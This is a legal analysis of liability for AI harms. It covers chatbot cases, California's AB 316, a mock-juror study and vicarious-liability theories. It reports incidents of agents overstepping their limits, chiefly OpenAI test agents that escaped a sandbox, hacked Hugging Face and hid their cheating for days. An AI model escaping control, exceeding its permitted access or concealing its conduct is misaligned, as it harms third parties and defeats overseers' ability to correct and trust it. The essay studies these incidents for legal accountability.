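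Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Business Law Today acknowledges that this was not a court decision, and other judges are free to ignore it. Its deterrent effect depends on how many customers complain. If 1,000 travellers a year each lost C$650 by relying on the same wrong answer, and all of them claimed, the airline would owe C$650,000, which is easily enough to pay for testing. If only ten of them pursued their claims for 15 months, as Moffatt did, the airline would owe C$6,500.

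### Google's AI Overviews

Google both develops and deploys AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and then described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent name changes. It had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

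The publishers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. They sought an interim injunction, which the Munich Regional Court mostly granted on 28 May. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

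German law lets the victim of an unlawful interference demand that whoever caused it stop, whether or not they were at fault. It distinguishes people who cause the interference directly from those who merely contribute to it. Germany's highest civil court had put search engines in the second group because they cannot check the whole internet in advance. Search engines therefore have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should protect AI Overviews.

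The judgment, LG München I (2026), rejects the comparison and treats the overviews as Google's own statements. The AI had evaluated its sources and arranged the result in its own words, with a summary, a list of warning signs and advice on what to do. It had also made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The publishers could not have sued the owners of those pages for something they never wrote, so shielding Google would have left the publishers with nobody to sue. The court added that people can use the internet well without AI summaries, so the overviews did not need the special protection given to search engines.

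Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker is not normally excused just because others could disprove the statement. Newspapers are already liable for misleading headlines, even though readers could correct them by reading the article. The judges added that the summary would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link.

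Although the court attributed the AI's statements to Google, it did not give Google the full benefits of being a speaker. German law strongly protects opinions, but the court gave the opinions among these statements less weight because they came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. It regarded the AI service mainly as a business activity. An AI's output can therefore count as the company's own when someone seeks to stop it, yet receive less protection than an opinion an employee wrote.

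It isn't clear how far this reasoning applies to a business that rents its AI. The court attributed the overviews to Google because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because Google alone could influence the algorithms. If the freight broker put a rented chatbot on its website and the chatbot accused a trucker of fraud, only the first reason would clearly apply. The broker can choose its supplier, restrict the topics and switch the chatbot off, but it can't retrain the model.

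The court also left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. But it refused to limit Google's duty after a complaint to obvious violations, since Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. The ruling gives a company in Google's position a strong reason to deal with complaints quickly, but a weaker reason to prevent errors that nobody has reported.

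The publishers received no damages because they had asked only for an injunction. If Google repeats the banned statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time. Google had already changed the overview, and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court held that this was not enough, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old text again. A claim for damages in Germany would generally require fault, as Moffatt's did in Canada. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

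In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomes the ruling. He argues that companies are liable for what their human writers get wrong, so excusing them for their AI's mistakes would reward them for replacing people. He cites tests that found errors in about 10% of AI Overviews and calculates that, at five trillion searches a year, this makes 16,000 faulty summaries a second. The figure assumes that every search produces an overview, and he accepts that most errors are harmless. In one harmful case, an overview falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and he has sued Google in Ontario.

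### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a Chinese user surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot made up a campus, kept stating that it existed after Liang objected, and generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. When Liang produced the university's own admissions information, the chatbot's reply included an admission of error and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

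The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), whose title calls the case China's first over an AI "hallucination", gives four reasons why the promise did not bind the company. An AI has no legal personality, so it can't act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The company had not used the model to set or communicate its own intentions. Ordinary expectations and business customs gave Liang no reasonable ground to rely on a randomly generated promise. And the company had never indicated that it would be bound by the model's output.

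The first reason is the weakest on its own. A vending machine has no legal personality either, and its owner still has to honour its prices. American contract statutes call software a tool for this reason. The second and third reasons better distinguish Liang's case from Moffatt's. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its own website to explain its own services, so a customer could reasonably take its answer about refunds as the airline's. Liang's chatbot answered questions about anything, and its promise was unrelated to any service the company offered. Under the court's second reason, a Chinese shop that uses a chatbot to quote its prices could well be bound by them.

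Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court classed the chatbot as a service, so product liability did not apply and Liang had to prove fault. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations* (2026), it described three duties for companies that offer such services:

- They must review strictly for content that the law prohibits.
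- They must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings where a professional question affects someone's safety or property.
- They must use the industry's standard methods to improve accuracy, and do more in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

The company had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window. It had also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these measures amounted to reasonable care. It added that Liang had shown no actual loss and that the false answer had not materially affected the application, so the company would have won even if it had been careless.

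Companies have reason to meet this standard but little legal reason to exceed it. An operator whose chatbot makes half as many errors as its competitors' is no better protected from a claim like Liang's than one whose chatbot only matches them. Xiao Wan, a judge of the court, defended the fault standard in a comment printed with Song and Wu's report, arguing that strict liability could slow innovation at an early stage. Xiao told the public to treat generative AI as an aid to finding information and to verify what it produces.

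Google made much the same argument about checking in Munich and lost, partly because different people were harmed. Liang had seen the warnings and could have looked up the university before relying on the answer. The publishers were not using Google's AI, and a warning to the person searching does little to protect someone the answer defames. A notice on the freight broker's website might defeat a shipper's claim, but it would not defeat the port terminal's.

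### The defence that California bars

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's sponsor, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

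If the terminal sued over the intrusion in California, the rule would cover the developer of the model, a software company that had adapted it for freight, and the broker that used it. The rule also covers individuals, so the user whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness class's booking system could not have blamed the agent's autonomy. Defendants can still blame one another, because the statute lets them present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The AI is neither a person nor an entity, so nobody can ask the jury to assign it a share of the fault.

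The statute also preserves every other affirmative defence and still allows evidence about causation and foreseeability. The broker could therefore argue that an outside hacker had disabled the terminal's system, that the terminal had left an old password in place, or that nobody could have foreseen a booking agent breaking into anything.

That last argument comes close to the one the statute forbids. A defendant cannot argue that the agent decided to act by itself, but can argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to act that way. A competent lawyer will use the second argument. The difference still matters, because the terminal can dispute the second argument with the developer's safety tests, reports of similar incidents and the broker's own records. As more agents misbehave in public, defendants will find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable. Had the first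 argument been allowed, it would have worked better as agents became more autonomous, which would have given deployers a reason to supervise them less.

AB 316 does not create strict liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for California's senators, notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. If the terminal sued for negligence, a broker that had spent the $200,000 on precautions would probably owe nothing, as before. The statute also leaves unchanged the thresholds at which a thinly capitalised broker finds care worthwhile, because it doesn't alter the standard of care or the assets the broker stands to lose.

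The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that an amendment on 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The Assembly had passed an earlier version by 70 votes to 1.

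People who analysed the bill disagreed about how much it would change. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported it, told the Judiciary Committee that it would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought that removing a defence might help plaintiffs win, encourage more lawsuits and raise insurance costs for public agencies that use AI. The first view seems more accurate, because the Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the defence. The only attempt the committee cited was Moffatt's case, and it attributed the words "separate legal entity" to Air Canada, although Rivers wrote them. The law's main benefit may be to save plaintiffs the time and money they would have spent fighting the argument. No reported court decision appears to have applied the statute yet.

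AI companies may find other defences more useful. In *Risks Not Assumed*, Chamberlain (2026) opposes a suggestion that AI developers could plead assumption of risk, a defence that can defeat a claim by someone who knew of a danger and accepted it. AB 316 leaves this defence available, and it would suit a company whose users click through a warning that the AI makes mistakes. It does not obviously apply to a claim by a terminal that never dealt with the company.

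### Utah and Colorado

Utah adopted a similar rule earlier, in its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act at issue. This rule is narrower than California's because it covers only generative AI and only laws that Utah's consumer protection agency enforces. Within those limits it bars more, because the defence fails even if the business doesn't claim that the AI acted autonomously. A shop whose chatbot invents a discount can't avoid liability by blaming the chatbot, however closely the shop supervised it. The state may still have to prove what the business knew, because some of Utah's rules on deceptive sales apply only to knowing or intentional deception.

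Colorado's 2026 rule for dividing fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is part of a law that, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes, replaced the state's earlier AI Act. Suppose a landlord uses a developer's screening software, the software unlawfully rejects an applicant, and the loss is $100,000. If a jury finds the developer 70% at fault and the landlord 30%, the landlord's share is $30,000.

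This gives each of them a reason to be careful about what it controls, and it stops a developer from leaving its customers to pay all the damages. But if courts read the law as making each defendant pay only its own share, an applicant whose landlord is a shell company with no money will recover at most $70,000. If either defendant were liable for the whole loss, the applicant could collect all of it from the developer.

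### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

Barring the excuse is meant to make the deployer pay. But jurors who privately blame the AI must reassign that blame once they learn that the AI can't bear any, and they may assign it to someone other than the deployer. In November 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* tested what people do in this position.

In one study, 199 Americans recruited online each received two of four written scenarios. In one scenario, scammers clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fake her kidnapping. In another, a man with a history of kidney problems follows an AI-generated weight-loss plan that a friend gave him. In a third, an editor gives an author's confidential manuscript to an AI system, and the manuscript leaks. In the last, an AI system deletes a business's files without asking, after the man who managed the server had ignored advice to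 make backups.

Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

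In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario, although no defence lawyer had suggested it. Across all participants, the AI was given some fault in 97 of 389 usable judgments, or about a quarter. Participants blamed the AI far more often in the manuscript and file-deletion scenarios, in which the AI company had a part in causing the harm. Those who see human-like qualities in the AI they use every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI, if at all.

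Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript identically at first, but reassigned the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | AI company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, after losing the AI option | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

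Participant A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B divided it among the parties in proportion to the blame each already had. Participant C raised the victim's and user's combined share by more than the AI's whole share, and reduced the company's.

The researchers used two measures of how blame shifted. The first counts any noticeable rise in the victim's or user's share as a leak, so it includes Participant B. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73%. It leaked only to the victim in 23 of them, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. The second measure counts only increases beyond a proportional split, so it excludes Participant B. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%.

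The first measure is more relevant to who pays, since a victim whose share rises from 10% to 12% loses money whatever the reason. But it overstates the problem, because most participants never blamed the AI. Blame leaked in about 18% of all judgments by the first measure and 7% by the second.

Assume the author's loss was $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share. With Participant A as the jury, the AI company would pay $55,000 and the author would bear $10,000. With Participant C, the company would pay $30,000 and the author would bear $25,000. If the user had no money, the author would recover only the company's $30,000. The company would have owed more, $40,000, if the jury had been allowed to blame the AI and nobody had paid the AI's share.

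The effect on deployers depends on who counts as one. The study uses the word for the company that offers the AI, but the editor also used the AI for their own purposes, and so is a deployer in the sense used here. When blame moves from the AI to the editor, it still falls on a deployer, though possibly one with much less money. When it moves to the author, it falls on someone who did not choose to use the AI.

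The last phase tested whether jurors would change their findings to help the victim get paid. Some American states deny any compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, and others deny it at 50%. Some make a partly responsible defendant also pay the other defendants' shares. The researchers gave about two-thirds of participants one of these all-or-nothing rules and gave the rest rules without thresholds. Only 10 of 258 judgments in the first group crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the second. One participant raised the AI company's share from 10% to the 51% needed to make it pay for everyone, and justified this by assuming that the company had promised to keep the data safe. Another reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

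The researchers conclude from this that legislatures could safely adopt joint and several liability for AI companies and users who fail to take reasonable care. The victim could then collect the whole award from either of them. In Participant C's case, the author could recover $75,000 from the AI company even if the editor was broke. California already does this for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not for pain and suffering. The change would not help in the 23 judgments where the extra blame went only to the victim.

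The participants were not typical jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed between 100 and 1,000 earlier online studies. They read one-paragraph stories without hearing lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. The researchers asked everyone to divide the fault a second time without the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how many people would have changed their answers anyway. In two of the four scenarios, the AI company had done nothing to cause the harm, so participants who moved the blame elsewhere may have been following the facts.

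The researchers told participants that the AI could not bear fault, but not that the company had to answer for what the AI did. A judge could tell jurors both, and they might then behave more like Participant A. AB 316 provides only the first rule, because it stops a defendant from blaming the AI's autonomy but does not treat the AI's conduct as the defendant's own.

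## Employer-style liability for AI agents, tested on the 2026 Hugging Face breach

California's AB 316 only takes away a defense, whereas employer liability makes a business pay for its workers' wrongs. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over, the employer owes the victim damages even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver well. This rule, called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), is the best-known form of vicarious liability. Under a version of it for AI agents, the freight broker could owe the port terminal $10 million even after spending $200,000 on precautions.

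Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI*, explains why the idea appeals to scholars. The victims of a typhoon bear their own losses, while a person who harms someone may have to pay. An algorithm is neither a natural event nor a person, but a person or company usually developed or deployed it. Making that party pay could compensate victims and give developers and deployers a reason to be careful.

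An employer is liable if it had the right to control how the worker did the job, the worker committed a wrong such as negligence, and the wrong was connected to the job. All three are harder to prove for an AI agent than for a human driver.

### Control, and the link to the job

In some ways the broker controls its agent more closely than it could control a human dispatcher, because it can record every message, block whole categories of action and switch the agent off. But it can't retrain the model, and it may not know how the agent will carry out a task. Courts face a similar problem when an agency lends a worker to another business, and they generally ask which of the two had the right to direct the work that caused the harm. Under that test, the broker is more likely to be responsible if the agent got into the terminal's system because the broker had given it too much access, and the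 developer is more likely to be responsible if the cause was a tendency the model acquired in training.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests that when a user sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, courts could apply the control test they use for independent contractors. A business that hires a contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's wrongs, because it chooses the result and leaves the method to the contractor. Applied mechanically, this test would reward deployers for supervising their agents less. A broker that dictated each step would look like an employer, but it could avoid that by typing "find a slot" and leaving the rest to the agent. The usual rule makes more sense for human contractors, who run their own businesses and can buy insurance. An AI agent has no money, so if the broker escaped liability, the terminal could collect only from the developer.

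Because liability depends on a link to the job, it may not apply when an agent strays from its instructions. In *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834, the judge said a master must pay if a servant takes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant goes off on "a frolic of his own". Yao would extend this idea to agents that change their own goals or take unapproved steps without checking with the user. For these cases, Yao also looks to strict product liability, which would shift attention from the user to the developer.

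The line between acting within the scope of a job and going on a frolic is hard to draw. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to arrange access, but not to make a payment of that size. In another case, the operator of a coding agent let it publish blog posts without review, and it published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. If a human employee had been told to write posts and wrote a defamatory one, the employer would have trouble arguing that it was a frolic.

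Human frolics usually have a private motive, such as visiting a friend. Agents that stray are more often pursuing the assigned goal by unacceptable means, which makes the link to the job easier to show. American courts have sometimes held employers liable even when the act didn't serve the employer's purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to a Coast Guard ship opened valves on the dry dock where it was under repair, and the dock flooded. The government had to pay because careless damage by sailors going to and from their ship was a foreseeable risk of its activity. On that reasoning, a deployer would be liable for the kinds of misbehaviour that agents are known for, even when a particular act didn't benefit the deployer.

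Yao proposes that courts use the log of an agent's messages and actions to find where it departed from its instructions. The log would often be better evidence than an employee's memory of events. But the deployer usually holds the log and may also decide how much of it to keep.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

The hardest element to apply to AI agents is the wrong itself. If a human dispatcher at the broker broke into the terminal's scheduling system to get a slot, the dispatcher would have wronged the terminal, and the broker would be liable for that wrong. Software owes nobody a duty of care and no criminal statute applies to it, so if an agent did the same thing, there would strictly speaking be no wrong for the broker to be liable for.

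Treating software as its user's tool, as the contract statutes do, doesn't close this gap. That theory is enough for contracts because an acceptance binds a business largely through how it looks to the other side. Treating the agent as a tool may also make the intrusion the broker's own act, but it doesn't make a careful broker negligent.

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should judge an AI's actions by objective standards. In their view, a business that replaces a person with software should owe no less care than before. A court would ask whether a reasonable human doing the agent's task would have acted as the agent did. If not, the deployer would be liable, as it would be for an employee.

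Suppose human dispatchers carelessly mishandle 30 of every 10,000 bookings, while the agent mishandles only five, but in ways no sensible person would. Under this test the broker pays for five mistakes instead of 30, so it gains by switching to the agent and again by fixing the remaining five. A court that looked at the agent's average record might excuse all five, and the broker would lose its reason to fix them. But the human standard can be too lenient when an agent can do more than a person. An agent may be able to check a thousand access rules in a second, and a court that asks only what a human could have done would excuse its failure to check them.

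Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would treat the machine as an agent without making it a legal person. This departs from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, under which a computer program is an instrument of its user and cannot be anyone's agent. The principal would be strictly liable for harm its AI agent causes. Because strict liability does not require a wrong, the absence of one would no longer prevent recovery.

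Diamantis offers criteria for judging such proposals. A model of vicarious liability should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption, and promote values in programming such as explainability. Diamantis finds that most available models fail them. A companion article, *Employed Algorithms*, proposes that a corporation should answer for an algorithm if it controls the algorithm and benefits from its work. This would handle the contractor problem better than a test based on method, because a broker that left every step to its agent would still take the profit.

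*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving AI agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. An agent that broke into the terminal's system would then have broken the law, and its deployer would have a wrong to answer for. This is the most direct solution, but a legislature would probably have to enact it, and would also have to define knowledge and intent for an AI agent.

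Ayres and Balkin's approach seems the easiest for courts to adopt now, at least for negligence, because judges and juries already compare defendants with an imaginary reasonable person. It is harder to apply when liability depends on what someone knew or meant. Ayres and Balkin would let the law ascribe intentions to an AI based on its behaviour, but courts are reluctant to do anything similar in criminal cases.

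### *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American ruling to use the word "agent" in an AI case, the agent is a company, so the problem of an agent that has committed no legal wrong does not arise. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants using Workday's software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

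Workday argued that it was not the employer and only supplied software. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss the main claims. US discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers. Mobley alleged that the employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding whom to reject, and Lin held that this could make Workday their agent. She contrasted its software with a spreadsheet, which filters applicants only as its user directs.

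The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended harm. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue age claims together. Both rulings came before any trial, and neither decided whether the software discriminates.

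Ordinary vicarious liability makes a principal pay for its agent's wrongs. *Mobley* could make the agent itself, the software vendor Workday, directly liable alongside the employers. This puts pressure on the company best able to correct the software. Workday told the court that employers had used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so one correction could affect far more people than any single employer's reforms. But the ruling depends on the wording of discrimination statutes. The port terminal has no comparable statute, so it would need to show that the vendor was itself at fault or had sold a defective product.

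### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the test was internal and that one of the models, not yet released, was running without its standard safety filters. OpenAI had built the models and was using them itself, with no customer involved, so it was both developer and deployer.

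Control is the easiest element to establish, because OpenAI set the task, chose the safeguards and could end the test. The link to the job is also fairly strong. According to The Record, OpenAI explained that the agent had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of answers for the evaluation. An employee who burgles an office to find the answers to a test set by the employer is doing the assigned work in a forbidden way. OpenAI's best counterargument might be that the agents were working against it. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony from Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, that the agents had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to conceal it. Employers don't usually answer for employees who are deceiving them for private gain, but it is hard to say what private gain an agent gets from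 passing a test.

At the same hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm addressed the missing wrong by suggesting that one take any of the long accounts of the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The result, he said, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". His suggestion applies Ayres and Balkin's comparison with a human to hundreds of agents at once.

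Treating an AI agent like an employee doesn't work under present law, because hacking statutes require knowledge or intent. To convict someone under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A company's guilty knowledge normally comes from its people, so if an employee hacks a rival for the company's benefit, a federal court can treat the employee's intent as the company's. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone, and the law doesn't recognise an agent as having a state of mind that could be attributed to OpenAI. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a charge under the current act. Even Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed that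 OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

The agents did leave something resembling evidence of knowledge. A lawsuit over the breach cites METR's finding that some of them called their conduct "out of scope and unethical" in their own reasoning, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Those words in an employee's diary could help convict both the employee and the company, but in an agent's log they mainly help to show what OpenAI could have discovered by reading it.

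Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that companies will find it harder to deny knowledge as incidents accumulate. The first company whose agents broke out could say it had no idea they would, but no company can say that after the third or fourth incident. This argument is plausible for recklessness, but knowing that agents sometimes hack is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular system without permission.

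### What Hugging Face asked for, and who sued

Hugging Face's demands soon after the breach were not a legal claim. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, Delangue wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither at the time and was not obliged to do so.

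In a negligence claim, a court can make a company pay for carelessly setting up a test environment, but the victim may get nothing if the AI escaped despite every reasonable precaution. The Next Web takes nearly the opposite view of what OpenAI owes, suggesting that an apology is enough if an engineer made the single mistake of setting up the test environment badly, and that a large fund makes sense if the AI escaped by itself, because the whole field would then have a new problem.

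Hugging Face had not sued by early October. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and attributed its inaction to unspecified "structural reasons". This may be because victims of AI companies are often also their customers or partners. After the breach, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its leading models without the safety filters that had hampered the investigation. Employer-style liability doesn't deter anyone if the people entitled to damages don't claim them.

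LASST sued instead, on 29 September 2026, in a California state court. It argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also relies on AB 316, but that law doesn't establish knowledge, so LASST still has to show that a human had it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

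LASST brought the claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the breach. This may be enough, because California's highest court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as an injury in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages.

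In November a group of nonprofits filed a broader suit under the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Like the earlier suit, it seeks only an injunction.

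California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its safeguards. Those would be wrongs committed by OpenAI's own people, and the agents' conduct is evidence of the danger. The legal argument therefore doesn't depend on attributing the agents' acts to the company, although California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out.

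According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the state is seeking an injunction, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any unlawful gains. The total fine will depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The total would be little more than $200,000 if each loss of control counted as one violation, but could reach $2.5 billion if each misled user counted as one and there were a million of them.

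No plaintiff in these suits is asking to be compensated for an AI agent's act as the victim of an employee's act would be. Ohm thinks existing negligence and product liability law might support such claims, but expects years of confusing decisions. He urged senators to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause physical injury, death, or damage to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face probably would not qualify as critical infrastructure, though a port terminal might.

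### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to change the federal hacking law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had announced the plan two days earlier, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) summarised it as liability for reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users.

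The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, has separate tests for operators and developers (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking.

The bill's test for developers would largely remove the problem with applying the federal law to the Hugging Face breach, because a developer would answer for its own failure to prevent the hack and nobody would have to decide whether the agent had broken the law. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities, so it would struggle to deny knowing that they had some. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is a negligence question, but the bill would attach criminal penalties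 to it.

The operator's test, which would apply to a broker renting its agent, is much harder to meet. A broker that has never looked at its agent's logs can say it didn't know the agent was likely to hack anyone. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only if the defendant suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it. A broker that never paid for monitoring might therefore escape liability, while one that paid for it and found three near misses would have created evidence that it knew of the risk.

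### What the deployer controls

The case for making deployers liable is that they make decisions victims can't, such as setting the agent's permissions. The broker can let its agent read the terminal's timetable without letting it log in to the scheduling system, and OpenAI decided to run its tests without the filters it uses in released products.

A deployer also decides how closely to supervise its AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. A company that expected to pay for each day of an intrusion would have had a strong reason to have someone watching on the first day.

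The deployer also chooses how many agents to run. Painter testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 in the evaluation, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. An employer has to pay a salary for each additional worker, which limits how many people it can put in a position to do harm. A deployer pays only for the computing power to run more copies of an agent. Negligence law does little to limit how many agents a careful deployer runs, just as it does little to limit how far a careful driver drives. This is an argument for making employer-style liability strict.

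Economists have long justified employers' liability partly on the grounds that most employees can't pay for serious harm. But employees still fear losing their jobs or going to prison, so the law can influence them directly as well as through the employer. An AI agent has no savings, career or liberty to lose. Any incentive the law creates has to work through the companies behind the agent, so it matters more to get those companies' incentives right.

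### When monitoring costs more than ignorance

Strict liability can discourage companies from monitoring their employees. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses companies that can detect employees' wrongs this way. Monitoring prevents some wrongs, because employees expect to be caught. But it also exposes wrongs that outsiders would never have traced to the company, and under strict liability the company pays for each one that comes to light. If monitoring adds more liability through exposure than it removes through prevention, the company is better off not monitoring.

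Suppose a deployer's agents get into other companies' systems 100 times a year, causing $50,000 of harm each time, and victims can trace only 20% of the intrusions to the deployer. Monitoring the agents would cost the deployer $300,000 a year and stop 60 of the intrusions. The deployer would then know about the other 40 and could either report them all or keep quiet, in which case victims would still trace 20% of them. The last column of the table adds a penalty for keeping quiet. The deployer pays $300,000 in total for each traced intrusion it didn't report, but only the $50,000 of damages for each intrusion it reported.

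| What the deployer does | Total cost to society | Deployer's cost, damages only | Deployer's cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Monitors and keeps quiet | $2.3 million | $700,000 | $2.7 million |
| Monitors and reports | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |

If damages are the only penalty, a deployer that reports everything pays more than twice as much as one that never monitored its agent, despite having prevented $3 million of harm. Keeping quiet about what it finds would be cheapest, but engineers talk and a plaintiff's lawyers can demand the logs. A deployer that expects its records to come out will therefore prefer not to keep any.

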